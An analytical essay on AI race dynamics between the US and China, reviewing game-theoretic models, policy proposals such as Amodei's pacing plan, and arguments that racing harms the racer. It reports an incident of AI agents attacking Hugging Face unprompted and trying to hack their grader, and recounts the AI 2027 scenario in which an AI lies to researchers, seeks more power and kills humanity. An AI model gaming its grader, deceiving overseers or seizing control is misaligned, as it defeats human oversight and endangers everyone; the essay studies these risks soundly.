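In the other models, fear of a shared disaster makes states more careful, but in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* it does not. The paper models two states developing AGI, whose value V changes unpredictably over time. Either state can deploy it at any moment, at a cost of I. The AGI is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it isn't safe, both states suffer a catastrophe of size D. If it is safe, the state that deployed second gets a share S of the value, which is close to zero in a winner-takes-all race.

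The state that goes first can expect (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I.

The state that follows can expect SπV − (1 − π)D.

A state prefers to go first when the first amount is larger than the second. Both include the expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so that term cancels. Going first is therefore better when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that doesn't contain D.

Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8, S is 0 and D is 200. A state then prefers going first to following when V is above 12.5, but going first has a positive expected payoff only when V is above 62.5. The range between these values is the "suicide region", where a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. If the catastrophe were ten times as large, the region would stretch from 12.5 to 512.5.

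At a value of 40, which is inside the original region, going first yields −18 and following yields −40, so a state that is sure its rival is about to deploy should deploy first. But both states could also wait, and as long as they do, each gets 0, which is better than −18. A state that expects its rival to wait should therefore wait as well, which makes this a stag hunt. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* leaves out this option on the grounds that the race is already under way and the rival's acceleration is the default. Its result therefore shows that the size of a catastrophe can't deter a state that believes the catastrophe is coming anyway, but it doesn't show that two states must believe this.

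The cancellation also fails if waiting gives any protection. The paper contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. The payoff from waiting is then 0, and in the example the threshold for going first rises to 62.5, which is where the suicide region ends. If the state that waits escaped only half of the damage, the threshold would be 37.5.

Time can provide such protection. If the rival needs another year and spends part of it on safety, its AGI may be less dangerous than one deployed today. If the rival's AGI would be safe with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8, letting the rival go first halves the chance of catastrophe, and the threshold is again 37.5.

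The same effect can work in the other direction. If a state believes its rival's AGI has only a 0.7 probability of being safe, it would rather go first at any value of V, even zero, and the larger the potential catastrophe, the stronger its motive. The paper calls this motive the saviour premium and quotes the heads of several AI companies who have justified racing in these terms. Both rivals can have this motive, although at most one can be right that it is the safer of the two.

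The paper also predicts that a "warning shot" (a serious but survivable AI accident) would not slow the race, because it would only make D look larger. But an accident might also convince both states that their systems are less safe than they thought. If their estimate of π fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 20. A threshold of 20 is still well inside the suicide region, so the prediction is roughly right as long as each state expects the other to keep racing. An accident that changed this expectation could stop the race.

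One remedy is a liability that falls only on the state that deploys first. A state would post collateral in advance and lose it if it deployed first without an independent safety certificate. Because the follower pays nothing, this cost doesn't cancel out. In a winner-takes-all race, a liability of D eliminates the suicide region, and a liability of 2D makes the first mover count its rival's losses as well as its own. Nobody could post enough collateral to cover a global catastrophe, but the paper argues that smaller sums would still raise the threshold.

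The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower about 44 percent of the value eliminates the suicide region. The necessary share approaches one half as the catastrophe gets larger.

If inspection shows a state that its rival is years from deploying, the state has no reason to hurry. But if it shows that the rival is nearly ready, the state may rush out an unsafe system. The paper therefore recommends combining inspection with a shared prize.

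### When unsafe habits spread

States and companies may not calculate as carefully as these models assume, and may instead copy whoever seems to be doing well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population when people imitate success.

In the model, developers meet in pairs and race through a number of rounds towards a large prize, earning income from ordinary products along the way. Some are always safe, which costs them money in each round. Some are always unsafe and work s times as fast. Others start safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. An unsafe developer has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. An inspector may also catch it in any round, and it then loses that round's income. Developers tend to switch to the strategies that earn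 more.

If the race is short, the prize matters far more than the income. Two developers share the prize whether both are safe or both are unsafe, but unsafe ones reach it s times as fast, and each keeps its winnings with probability 1 − p. Safety is therefore better for the developers as a group when p is above 1 − 1/s.

Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, and wins faster in either case. Safety therefore spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

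With s at 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, imitation leads developers to cut corners, although all of them would earn more if nobody did. Han and colleagues want regulation in this range. Below 0.33, they think regulation would block useful risk-taking, and above 0.78, developers become safe without it. With five developers instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 0.94, because it is more likely that at least one is unsafe and takes the prize.

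In a long race, the prize is far off, so developers care mainly about income from their products. Suppose each round's market is worth 4, safety costs 1, and inspectors catch an unsafe developer half the time.

| Race | Chance of a setback | Better for the developers as a group | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Below 0.33 | Cutting corners | Cutting corners |
| Short | 0.33 to 0.78 | Safety | Cutting corners |
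| Short | Above 0.78 | Safety | Safety |
| Long | Below 0.33 | Cutting corners | Safety |
| Long | Above 0.33 | Safety | Safety |

The fourth row shows the case of needless regulation. If the chance of a setback is 0.1, developers under this inspection regime come to act safely and earn 1 each per round. Without inspectors, they would cut corners and earn 1.8 each per round after allowing for setbacks.

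Han and colleagues find that in a long race with p between 0.25 and 0.5, caution can spread too far even without inspectors. This finding depends on an odd feature of their payoffs. A developer that starts out safe and then copies an unsafe rival never suffers a setback, although it is cutting corners too. If it ran the same risk as its rival, this range would disappear.

Inspection has almost no effect in a short race. Losing a round's income means little to a developer that is about to win a huge prize, and Han and colleagues find that longer suspensions don't help either. To work, a penalty has to take away part of the prize. With s at 1.5 and a 60 percent chance of a setback, safety would start to spread if unsafe winners had to give up more than about 44 percent of their winnings. A regulator could also reduce s by making cutting corners save less time.

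Stafford and Trager object to the evolutionary approach because it assumes that developers make no strategic choices and that a process like natural selection can weed out the unsafe ones. The objection is fair for a race that happens once. Developers can learn from each other's failures when the product is ordinary, but they may get no second chance with superintelligence.

A larger problem is that Han and colleagues measure welfare only by the developers' average earnings. The worst that can happen to a developer is to lose what it has earned. They also study setbacks that ruin its competitor, but the public still loses nothing. If each setback did ten times as much harm to the public as to the developer, the risk at which cutting corners stops being worthwhile in the short race would fall from 33 percent to about 3 percent. The argument for leaving developers alone is reasonable for a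 product whose failures hurt mainly its maker, but it doesn't apply to systems that could harm everyone.

### Regulating without knowing which race it is

A regulator is unlikely to know how large the risk is, how close the developers are to the prize or how much they fear losing. Some policies are poor choices under this uncertainty. Widening the gap between two rivals might persuade the laggard to give up, but it might also make the laggard desperate or rule out a pact. Publishing a small safety improvement might save a reckless developer from disaster, but it might also tempt a cautious one to deploy.

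Reducing the difference between winning and losing usually makes a race safer. It makes developers who are behind less desperate, weakens the motive to go first and gives developers less reason to copy a reckless winner. The main exception is the knowledge-sharing pact, which can fail if the leader has too little to fear from a race, though the developers then race for a smaller prize.

Rules about deployment also look more reliable than fines on income. If a developer can't deploy or profit from a system until outsiders have tested it, it gains much less by skimping on safety, whether the prize is near or far. The drawback is that testing delays safe systems too. A regulator can limit unnecessary delay by making the length of the tests depend on what they find, and by exempting products that could harm few people besides their makers. If a failure could be catastrophic for the public, delaying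 a safe system is probably a less serious mistake than releasing an unsafe one.

All of this assumes that the rules apply to every competitor. In Han and colleagues' short race, an unsafe developer competing against a safe one wins the whole prize unless it suffers a setback. A national regulator that slows only its own companies could therefore help a less careful rival abroad.

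## The case for staying ahead

A country that fears its own rules will help a foreign rival can try to get far enough ahead that it can adopt those rules without losing its lead. People who want the United States, or democracies as a group, to lead in AI draw two different policies from this idea. One is to develop AI as fast as possible. The other is to build a lead over China and use part of that time to work on safety. Supporters of both policies think a Chinese victory would be a disaster, but they disagree about how dangerous AI itself is and what a lead is for.

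### Full speed

President Donald Trump's argument for full speed is that "whoever wins AI wins". *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he opposes slowing down because the United States is ahead of China and must not lose that advantage. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The White House predicted in its 2025 plan that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

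The case for staying ahead starts with how much a country could gain from powerful AI. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an interview from February 2025, Amodei compared powerful AI to a country of 10 million people who could each win a Nobel Prize in any field. A government with that workforce could speed up its science and economy, analyse intelligence, and control swarms of drones. Some of the workforce could build better AI, so an early lead might grow.

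Advocates of full speed add that China won't stop. If they are right, American restraint only moves the danger of AI to laboratories that Americans can't inspect, and leaves the United States weaker when the danger arrives. A slower pace could also mean many people die who could have been saved, since even Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

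Bessent's remark amounts to assuming very high enmity. Suppose the payoff for losing to a rival in the worked game falls from 1 to 0, the same as for a catastrophe. If the rival races, a developer then gets 0 by holding back and an expected 5 × (1 − p) by racing, where p is the risk of catastrophe when both race. Racing therefore has the higher expected payoff unless catastrophe is certain.

This argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on both premises. If the rival would hold back in return, restraint is still better once the risk from a lone racer passes 0.4. If losing is bad but bearable, say worth 4, the risk matters again. With a lone racer's risk at 0.5, holding back against a racing rival yields 2 and racing yields 7 × (1 − p), so racing stops being worthwhile when p passes about 0.71. The New Indian Express makes the related point that, in Roussel and colleagues' model, Trump's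 and Bessent's statements put the winner's advantage at its maximum, which leaves the least room for an agreement.

Some advocates also think the risk is small. Trump has called fear of AI a "hoax". David Sacks, who has advised him on AI, argues that legal liability already gives companies a reason to avoid harm. Liability is a reasonable way to handle ordinary accidents, but a court can act only after the damage is done, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

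A more basic problem with the full-speed argument is that it gives Americans a reason to stay ahead of China, but not to build the largest lead they can. Trump himself says the United States is already ahead. If a leader can slow down somewhat and still finish first, extra speed adds little to its security and may reduce safety.

### Aschenbrenner's argument and what has changed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the national-security case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought computing power and the efficiency of algorithms were each growing roughly threefold a year. Extending both trends, he concluded that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He argued that companies could then run enormous numbers of automated researchers and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

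Aschenbrenner based the military part of his argument on the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with far more advanced weapons routed one of the world's largest armies in 100 hours of ground fighting. If superintelligence can do decades of military research in a few years, a country that gets it a year or two before its rivals could have an advantage of that size. He thought the leader might even be able to disable its rival's nuclear weapons. In race-model terms, he assumed a very large prize and very high decisiveness, since a lead of months might be enough.

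He expected a treaty to be unstable for the same reason, since either side could break it and gain a decisive lead before the other caught up. He also thought China could compete by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing secrets that American laboratories guarded badly.

But Aschenbrenner didn't want the United States to race at full speed to the end. He feared that a close race would leave no time to make superintelligence safe, so he wanted a lead large enough to "cash in" part of it on alignment. Once the United States was clearly winning, it could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for staying out of the race, much like the bargain that Stafford and Trager modelled. His position is therefore closer to Anthropic's than to Trump's.

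Aschenbrenner's forecast about automated research has held up well. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. Aschenbrenner's prediction that the US government would run the final stage by 2027 or 2028 looks less accurate, since competing private companies are still developing the technology.

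China has also kept close by more ordinary means than he emphasised. One is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) described it as a way for Chinese laboratories to make up for their shortage of computing power. Strict security at American laboratories can't prevent this, because rivals can collect outputs from any model a company sells access to.

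### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) develops the idea of a protected lead into two scenarios for 2028, one in which the United States and its allies are far ahead of China and one in which China is close behind. In both scenarios, Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by then.

| | Democracies far ahead | China close behind |
|---|---|---|
| US policy from 2026 | Tighter chip controls, action against distillation, faster adoption of AI | Loopholes stay open, or controls loosen |
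| Gap between the best models | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| World market | American AI dominates outside a small group of autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
| Cybersecurity | American defenders gain an advantage | Chinese hackers gain more access to critical infrastructure |

Three kinds of policy lead to the first scenario. The United States would stop chip smuggling, block Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. It would punish distillation and help American companies detect it. And it would promote exports of American AI so that other countries don't come to depend on Chinese systems. The second scenario could happen without any new decision by Washington, though looser controls would make it more likely. Trump loosened them in December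 2025, when he said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

Anthropic argues that a larger American lead would make AI safer. It says that when Chinese laboratories are close behind, companies on both sides feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments hesitate to regulate. It also considers Chinese developers less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. In an American government test using a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

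These figures support the claim that American AI models were harder to misuse. They provide little evidence about which country is more likely to lose control of a much more capable system, which is the most important risk in the race models.

The comparison relies heavily on computing power. Anthropic expects Huawei to produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. The company argues that better algorithms can't make up the difference, because finding them also takes computing power. If that argument is wrong, or if the controls push China to build a strong chip industry sooner, the lead of 12 to 24 months may never appear. Anthropic thinks there is little evidence that China's chipmakers will catch up.

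The second scenario is also closer to the present than it first seems. Anthropic warns in its introduction that China might overtake the United States, but in the scenario Chinese models are still a few months behind, and China gains mainly by putting them to use faster. Anthropic estimates that American models were at least several months ahead in May 2026, so across the two scenarios it is comparing a much larger lead with roughly the existing one.

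Neither scenario includes a loss of control over AI, or an agreement to slow down that comes before the American lead. In the first scenario, the lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but nobody uses it to go more slowly, and it keeps growing. Anthropic also writes that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. Without a finish line, it is harder to argue that any particular month of the lead is indispensable.

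Anthropic has a commercial interest in controls on chips and distillation, since they would weaken its Chinese competitors. That isn't a reason to reject its argument, but its estimates of what the controls would achieve deserve independent checking.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei had already argued in a January 2026 essay that limits on chip sales to China would give democracies a lead, or "buffer", that they could use to build AI more carefully, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026) reports. In June, he called for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and for governments to have the power to block their release. By September, he wanted companies to slow down as well.

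In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI systems are starting to speed up the development of their successors, so AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second is an incident in July. During a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that graded them. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar, more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

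Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too simple to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures directly. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He would have companies keep training models but take the time to make each one safe, and have outsiders confirm that they had done so.

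His plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines the training process as well as the finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals.
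2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They need government support, because competition law may forbid some of these agreements. Amodei considers regulation of all leading American companies the most effective method, since it also covers those that refuse to cooperate.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states where they can check compliance. The New Indian Express describes four levels of ambition. The lowest is a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and the highest is a full pause. Between them come testing before release and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

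Amodei pairs the plan with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against smuggling, distillation and the use of foreign data centres. The Indian Express reports that he wants to widen the American lead over the next three to five years, partly so that both sides have more room to negotiate limits later. He doubts a full global pause is likely, because verifying compliance would be extremely difficult.

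In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) proposed turning much of this into law, including a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. He again rejected halting AI development, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that careful developers can make it safe.

### How much safety a lead can buy

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argues that democracies can slow down unilaterally only by the amount of their lead, because Chinese projects could otherwise pull ahead.

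If the United States is 12 months ahead and halves its pace while China continues at full speed, China draws level after 24 months. In that time the United States makes the progress that would have taken it 12 months at full speed, so it gains 12 extra months for safety work. If it slowed to three-quarters speed instead, China would need 48 months to draw level, but the gain would still be 12 months. However much the United States slows down, the extra time it gains before China catches up equals its initial lead.

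The lead of 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's first scenario would therefore allow exactly the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the existing lead at six to seven months, which would allow about half of one extra year. This explains why he wants to widen the lead and slow down at the same time. This estimate is too pessimistic if China depends on copying American models, because a US slowdown would then slow China too.

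A country can also use a lead only once. If it uses all 12 months of its lead for safety work, it will be level with China when it reaches the most dangerous stage, in the kind of close race that Anthropic says makes companies careless. To do a year of safety work and still be six months ahead, it would need an 18-month lead.

Some precautions cost much less than that. Observer reports that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons misuse account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of its models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at about ten times China's. A country with that advantage can easily afford such filters, so the dispute is about measures that delay new capabilities.

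A leader can also use its lead for safety in Armstrong and colleagues' public-information formula, which sets the leader's safety level at the gap divided by enmity. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. If the gap doubles, it can take full precautions. But the relevant enmity is the runner-up's, because the runner-up decides whether to cut corners to overtake. If chip controls double the gap but also raise China's enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level stays at 0.6. Bauschard raises a similar worry, that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act.

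A column in The New Indian Express applies Roussel and colleagues' model to Amodei's plan, using the case in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake. According to the column, greater fear of a catastrophe makes the laggard in that model stop racing, but a shortage of chips doesn't. The column therefore faults Amodei for writing much more about chips than about sharing evidence of danger with Beijing. The criticism is fair, though chip controls could still make a laggard that keeps racing less likely to overtake the leader.

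### Will the leader be cautious?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader uses its whole lead to improve safety, because it gains nothing from winning by a wider margin. A real leader can also use its lead to sell better products, attract investors or pursue a military advantage. *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, has one ending in which the American leader slows down and another in which it keeps racing and loses control of its AI.

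The lead over China is also a national lead, but each company decides how fast to go. Anthropic's closest competitors are American. If Anthropic alone slowed by six months, it might lose its place to OpenAI or Google, and the United States would hardly have slowed at all. A longer national lead doesn't relieve the pressure to keep up with domestic rivals, and could increase it if American companies had less foreign competition and fought one another for a larger market.

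In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race while it prepares to go public. In January, Amodei himself called AI a "glittering prize" that makes restraint very difficult.

History offers only limited reassurance, because the leaders in two past races found new reasons to continue once the original rival had fallen back. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project as a result, but his colleagues carried on, partly because the war with Japan continued. The American missile build-up also went on after the fear of being behind had passed.

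Trying to lead can also speed up the race. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field, and that a company can still influence others' safety practices from second place. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is encouraging its competitors both to improve their safety and to race to superintelligence. He considers this a poor trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

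Amodei replies that a careful leader can change what its rivals do, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds Anthropic's record mixed. Even a perfect record would only show how one company behaved under its present management.

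The better reply is that a lead makes caution possible, and rules can then require it. A company one month ahead may be unable to wait for a safety test even if it wants to, but with a one-year lead it can wait, and embedded evaluators can report whether it does. A law that applied to every American company would also remove the fear that a domestic competitor will take advantage of the delay.

This reply depends on the US government rather than on the leader's good character. Amodei's plan requires Washington to give up part of the American lead, which Trump treats as something to protect. A government that believes "whoever wins AI wins" has little reason to give up any of its lead, whether that lead is six months or two years.

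## The case that racing defeats the racer

A government can believe that "whoever wins AI wins" and still have good reason not to race. Several writers argue that racing is against the racer's own interest, because the power that makes superintelligence worth winning also makes the race dangerous for the winner. Their argument has five steps:

1. Superintelligence would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage.
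2. Rival states can see this coming, so they have reason to steal the technology or attack before it is finished.
3. An AI strong enough to defeat any army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and haste makes losing control more likely.
4. Each state should therefore prefer a world where nobody races to one where everybody does.
5. So each state should hold back.

The last step is the hardest to defend. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides prefer mutual restraint, yet each does better by racing.

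### The race in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is the best-known story of a race that destroys its winner. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario with Scott Alexander and three others in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people.

The leading American company in the story is OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, and its government begins to merge the country's AI research around DeepCent.

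OpenBrain focuses on automated AI research. In early 2026, its AI helps it make algorithmic progress 50 percent faster than its staff could alone. By January 2027, a new model called Agent-2 has tripled the pace, and OpenBrain decides not to release it. In February, China steals the model with an insider's help, copying its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in fragments from about 25 servers in less than two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little damage because China has cut its main AI data centre off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

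In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help create Agent-3, which codes better than any person. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, but algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because research has other bottlenecks. Later that year, researchers discover that OpenBrain's AI has been lying to them about interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. They suspect it lied because the finished research could expose its real goals. The story leaks and causes an outcry.

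A committee of company leaders and government officials must now decide whether to continue at full speed or go back to a weaker model. The evidence is frightening but speculative, and China is only a few months behind. The committee members would also lose much of their power by slowing down.

A lead of a few months matters so much because AI is doing the research. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that a superhuman AI researcher would make algorithmic progress 25 times as fast as people working alone. At that speed, a three-month lead is worth more than six years of human research, unless diminishing returns set in first.

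*AI 2027* has two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain does not slow down. Its AI performs extremely well on tests, and the government uses it throughout the military and in policymaking. The AI cites the race with China to argue that it should be given ever more responsibility. It then helps the United States build vast numbers of robots and, once it has enough, releases a bioweapon that kills everyone.

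In the slowdown ending, the United States merges its leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers. The merged project switches to a design that reasons in a form people can read, which lets researchers catch misalignment as it appears, and eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. China's superintelligence is misaligned but weaker, so the United States trades resources in deep space for its cooperation. The committee has enough power to rule the world but uses it mostly well.

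China does not hold back in either ending. The United States can slow down because merging its projects gives OpenBrain more computing power. The slowdown ending therefore supports building a lead and using it to work on safety at least as much as it supports mutual restraint.

Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario a forecast and "not a recommendation or exhortation", although a 2026 sequel recommends an international deal. They wrote the race ending first, then added the other ending to show a more hopeful outcome. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

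The scenario is limited evidence that racing is self-defeating. OpenBrain loses only because its AI is misaligned, which is an assumption about the technology. If the AI had obeyed its makers, the same decision to race could have left them in charge of the world.

### How the reason for racing becomes a reason against it

Katzke and Futerman try to make the case without assuming that AI will be misaligned. They start from two premises that advocates of racing already accept. One is that superintelligence would give whoever builds it first a decisive strategic advantage (they call it a decisive military advantage). The other is that states understand this and put their own survival first.

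They argue that superintelligence could give such an advantage only if it arrived in a sudden leap, because rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because nobody can dominate a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

A government that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to strike first. It might hit data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, and hope that the United States would not respond with all-out nuclear war. In one wargame that Katzke and Futerman cite, direct military conflict was a regular outcome for players who had fallen behind.

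They consider three ways the United States might escape this danger, and each weakens the case for racing:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- The United States might hide its project. But its data centres, energy use and supply chains would probably give it away.
- China might think it could win, and so see no need to attack. But the race would then be so close that neither side had time for safety.

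The risk of theft creates a similar dilemma. If Chinese spies can steal the American model, the American project speeds up China's. If they can't, China has more reason to attack.

The argument about war is plausible, but there is some tension between its claims, because a rival needs warning to attack in time, whereas a decisive leap has to be sudden. Katzke and Futerman can reply that the construction would be visible long before the leap. China would then know the project existed, but not when it would succeed. It would have to weigh the risk of a war now against a defeat that might never come, and it might well choose to wait.

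The argument about control has two parts. The first is about how bad a loss of control would be. If an AI could overwhelm every army in the world, then almost by definition its makers couldn't stop it by force either. A state that fears domination by a rival should therefore fear its own AI about as much.

The second part, that a decisive advantage makes losing control more likely, is less certain. Methods for controlling one generation of AI may fail on a much more capable one, and a sudden leap leaves little time to find new methods. But the automated researchers that produce the leap could also work on alignment, as Aschenbrenner hopes. A race makes this less likely because it pressures each side to use these researchers to improve capabilities instead.

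Even if the United States avoids war and keeps control of its AI, it faces a third danger. A company, a project leader or part of the security services with superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies. That would make a coup much easier, so winning the race could end the democracy that Americans were trying to protect.

A racer has to avoid all three dangers. If it has an 80 percent chance of avoiding each one, it has only a 51 percent chance of avoiding all three, even if it is certain to finish first.

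But a race can be against a country's interest and still appeal to the people who decide whether to run it. A domestic takeover would be a disaster for most citizens, though the officials who ended up in charge might see it as a prize. The committee in *AI 2027* has a similar conflict of interest.

### Would a race really lead to war?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three risks for a country that races: being overtaken by a rival, provoking a war, and losing control of its AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack on purpose, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a programme, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extraordinarily dangerous. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in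 the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

A war could also start without anyone deciding to stop a rival's project. Governments can count missiles but can't reliably measure AI capabilities, so each side might think it would win. AI could give leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and weaker states might let it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI could help a country find its opponent's submarines and missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make leaders quick to attack.

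In a paper for Perry World House, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could improve strategic stability. Rendall and colleagues cite her among those who suggest that AGI could reduce wars caused by misperception, since it might be less prone to human bias and emotion. This is possible once reliable AGI exists, but racers would first have to get through the period when AI is powerful, unreliable and hard to measure.

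The risks of war and carelessness also depend on different beliefs about superintelligence. A government that takes it seriously has more reason to attack a rival that is about to build it. A government that thinks it is fantasy is unlikely to start a war over it, but is also unlikely to take precautions. The argument against racing is therefore weaker if it assumes both risks are at their highest at once.

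Rendall and colleagues object to Aschenbrenner's plan to build a large American lead and then negotiate safety rules from a position of strength. They argue that the plan would work only if the United States reached superintelligence before China attacked, and then either intimidated China into accepting its rules or disarmed and overthrew the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. The US government would also have to want safety rules, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be aligned.

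### What the winner would gain

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant for most of their argument that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, but they doubt it. If AI develops through numbered levels of capability, advocates of racing seem to imagine a level at which AI can defeat anything weaker, even AI just one level behind, but a country might need AI at level 30 while its rivals were still at level 15. Rivals could prevent such an enormous lead by copying the leader's models, stealing them or sabotaging its data centres.

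One objection is that automated AI research could turn a small lead into an enormous one. Those who argue that racing is self-defeating reply that such rapid progress would also make AI harder to control, and a country that has lost control of its AI has no advantage to use.

AI could overwhelm humanity even if it doesn't let one country dominate another. Whether a country can dominate its rival depends on how much more capable its AI is than the rival's, whereas the danger of losing control depends on how much more capable AI is than people. Two countries with equally powerful AI might be unable to defeat each other, and both might still lose control of it.

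Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that the danger doesn't end when somebody wins. They list five possible routes to catastrophe, by which they mean at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- a misaligned AI seizes power;
- a person or group uses an obedient AI to dominate the world;
- a country starts a war to prevent its rival from getting AGI;
- a series of smaller disruptions makes society collapse;
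- people gradually hand over control because competition rewards those who rely on AI.

Alignment research alone can remove only the first. The others depend partly on laws, negotiations and institutions, which take time to develop however fast AI improves.

A race also makes safety research less useful. Much of that research measures how dangerous a model is, and a warning is worth little to a developer that can't stop. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain's researchers catch their AI lying, but in the race ending the company carries on.

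### Countries that can't compete

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) includes countries that are too weak to race. It assumes that no international agreement prevents the development of dangerous AI, and that access to the best AI largely determines which countries have power. Once AI has automated most AI research, the best system also improves fastest, so the leader's advantage grows until nobody can resist it.

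Under these assumptions, the superpowers race with heavy state support, with three possible outcomes. One superpower may dominate the world. People may lose control of AI and either go extinct or permanently lose power. Or a superpower falling behind may attack and start a major war. Both superpowers lose in every outcome except the first, which only the leader wins.

An attack becomes more likely if AI progress is predictable or easy for outsiders to see, because the laggard can then tell that it will lose if it waits. Transparency can therefore be dangerous unless it supports an agreement.

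Middle powers have few options in this model, because they have little chance of winning the race and none of them can force a superpower to stop. A middle power can ally itself with a superpower and hope for the best, which Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager". The wager pays off only if the superpower finishes first, keeps control of its AI, avoids a ruinous war and then treats its ally well. Even then, the ally has no recourse if the superpower later violates its sovereignty. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a follow-up paper by the same group, proposes that middle powers make a binding agreement to prevent superintelligence, without waiting for the superpowers to cooperate.

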